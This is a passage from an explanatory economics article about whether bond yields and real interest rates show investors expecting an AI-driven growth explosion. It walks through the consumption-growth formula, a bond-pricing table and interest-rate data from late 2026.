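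The model also assumes that AI output sells at the same price however plentiful it becomes, so it leaves out the weak links that could give a hospital far more charting than it needs. It assumes, too, that global investors supply as much capital as companies want at a fixed return. But Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' investment in 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. The companies increasingly depend on leases, private loans and outside partners, who could withdraw well before it is clear whether the technology has succeeded.

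### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 to look at interest rates instead. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and some will want to borrow against their future income. With fewer savers and more borrowers, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise. A standard formula expresses this as

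*real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption*

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to someone as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent a year and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 15 percent gives a rate of 16 percent.

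Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the same reasoning to AI that might kill everyone, because people would also save less for a future they did not expect to see. Low rates would therefore be evidence against both rapid growth and extinction. High rates would not show which of the two investors expected. Because long-term real rates were low in early 2023, the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

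The signal is strong only if investors are fairly confident. Suppose consumption will grow either 2 percent or 15 percent a year for the next ten years. Pricing a safe ten-year bond with θ at 1 gives the following results.

| Chance of 15 percent growth for ten years | Rise in the ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.7 percentage points |
| 25 percent | 1.9 points |
| 50 percent | 4.3 points |
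| 100 percent | 12.0 points |

A 10 percent chance of much faster growth raises expected growth by 1.3 percentage points but the interest rate by only 0.7. A bond pays the same amount in either case, and its owner needs the money more if growth stays ordinary, so the ordinary case counts for more in the bond's price than in expected growth.

Wachter and Wachter find an even weaker effect. In their model, AI raises the safe real interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because people who are unsure about the future also want safe savings. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points. If that is right, low real rates can rule out that investors confidently expect a growth explosion, but not that they see a serious chance of one.

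The argument also depends on who gets richer. Bonds pay more only if the people who buy them expect to consume more. If AI raises profits while wages stay flat, a saver who lives mainly on wages has no reason to stop saving. The owners of AI companies would have a reason, but they might prefer investing in more data centres to spending.

### What current rates show

In late October 2026 the average rate on a 30-year US mortgage was 7.32 percent, slightly below its 50-year average of 7.68 percent, according to J.P. Morgan figures that Lichtenberg quotes. Mortgage rates are usually about two percentage points above the rate on ten-year government bonds, which implies a ten-year rate of a little over 5 percent. If investors expect inflation of 2.5 to 3 percent over the decade, the real rate is roughly 2.5 percent. Bonds whose payments rise with inflation measure the real rate more directly,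 but an error of half a point in this estimate would not matter much. The estimate is below the 3 percent real rate that the standard formula gives for an economy with ordinary growth, so bond investors as a group are not counting on a growth explosion by 2036.

Baker reports, however, that the ten-year Treasury rate rose by about one percentage point in a year, and that most commentators attribute the bulk of the rise to AI spending. If all of it reflected expectations of faster growth, the calculation behind the table would imply about a 14 percent chance that consumption grows 15 percent a year for a decade. That estimate is probably far too high, because several other things also push rates up.

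Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which raises interest rates whether or not the data centres pay off. The Federal Reserve's preferred measure of consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026, so lenders may want compensation for inflation. Government borrowing also matters, and the Trump administration has requested $1.5 trillion for the military for fiscal 2027. Baker suspects that investors simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher in the near future.

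Comparing bonds that mature at different dates would help separate these explanations. If the Federal Reserve were the main cause, real rates for the next two or three years should have risen most. If investors expected a growth explosion in the early 2030s, they should now demand higher real rates for lending between, say, 2031 and 2036, even if rates for 2027 hardly moved. Heavy government borrowing could also raise those later rates, so the evidence for expected growth would be stronger if they moved after major AI releases and not after budget news.
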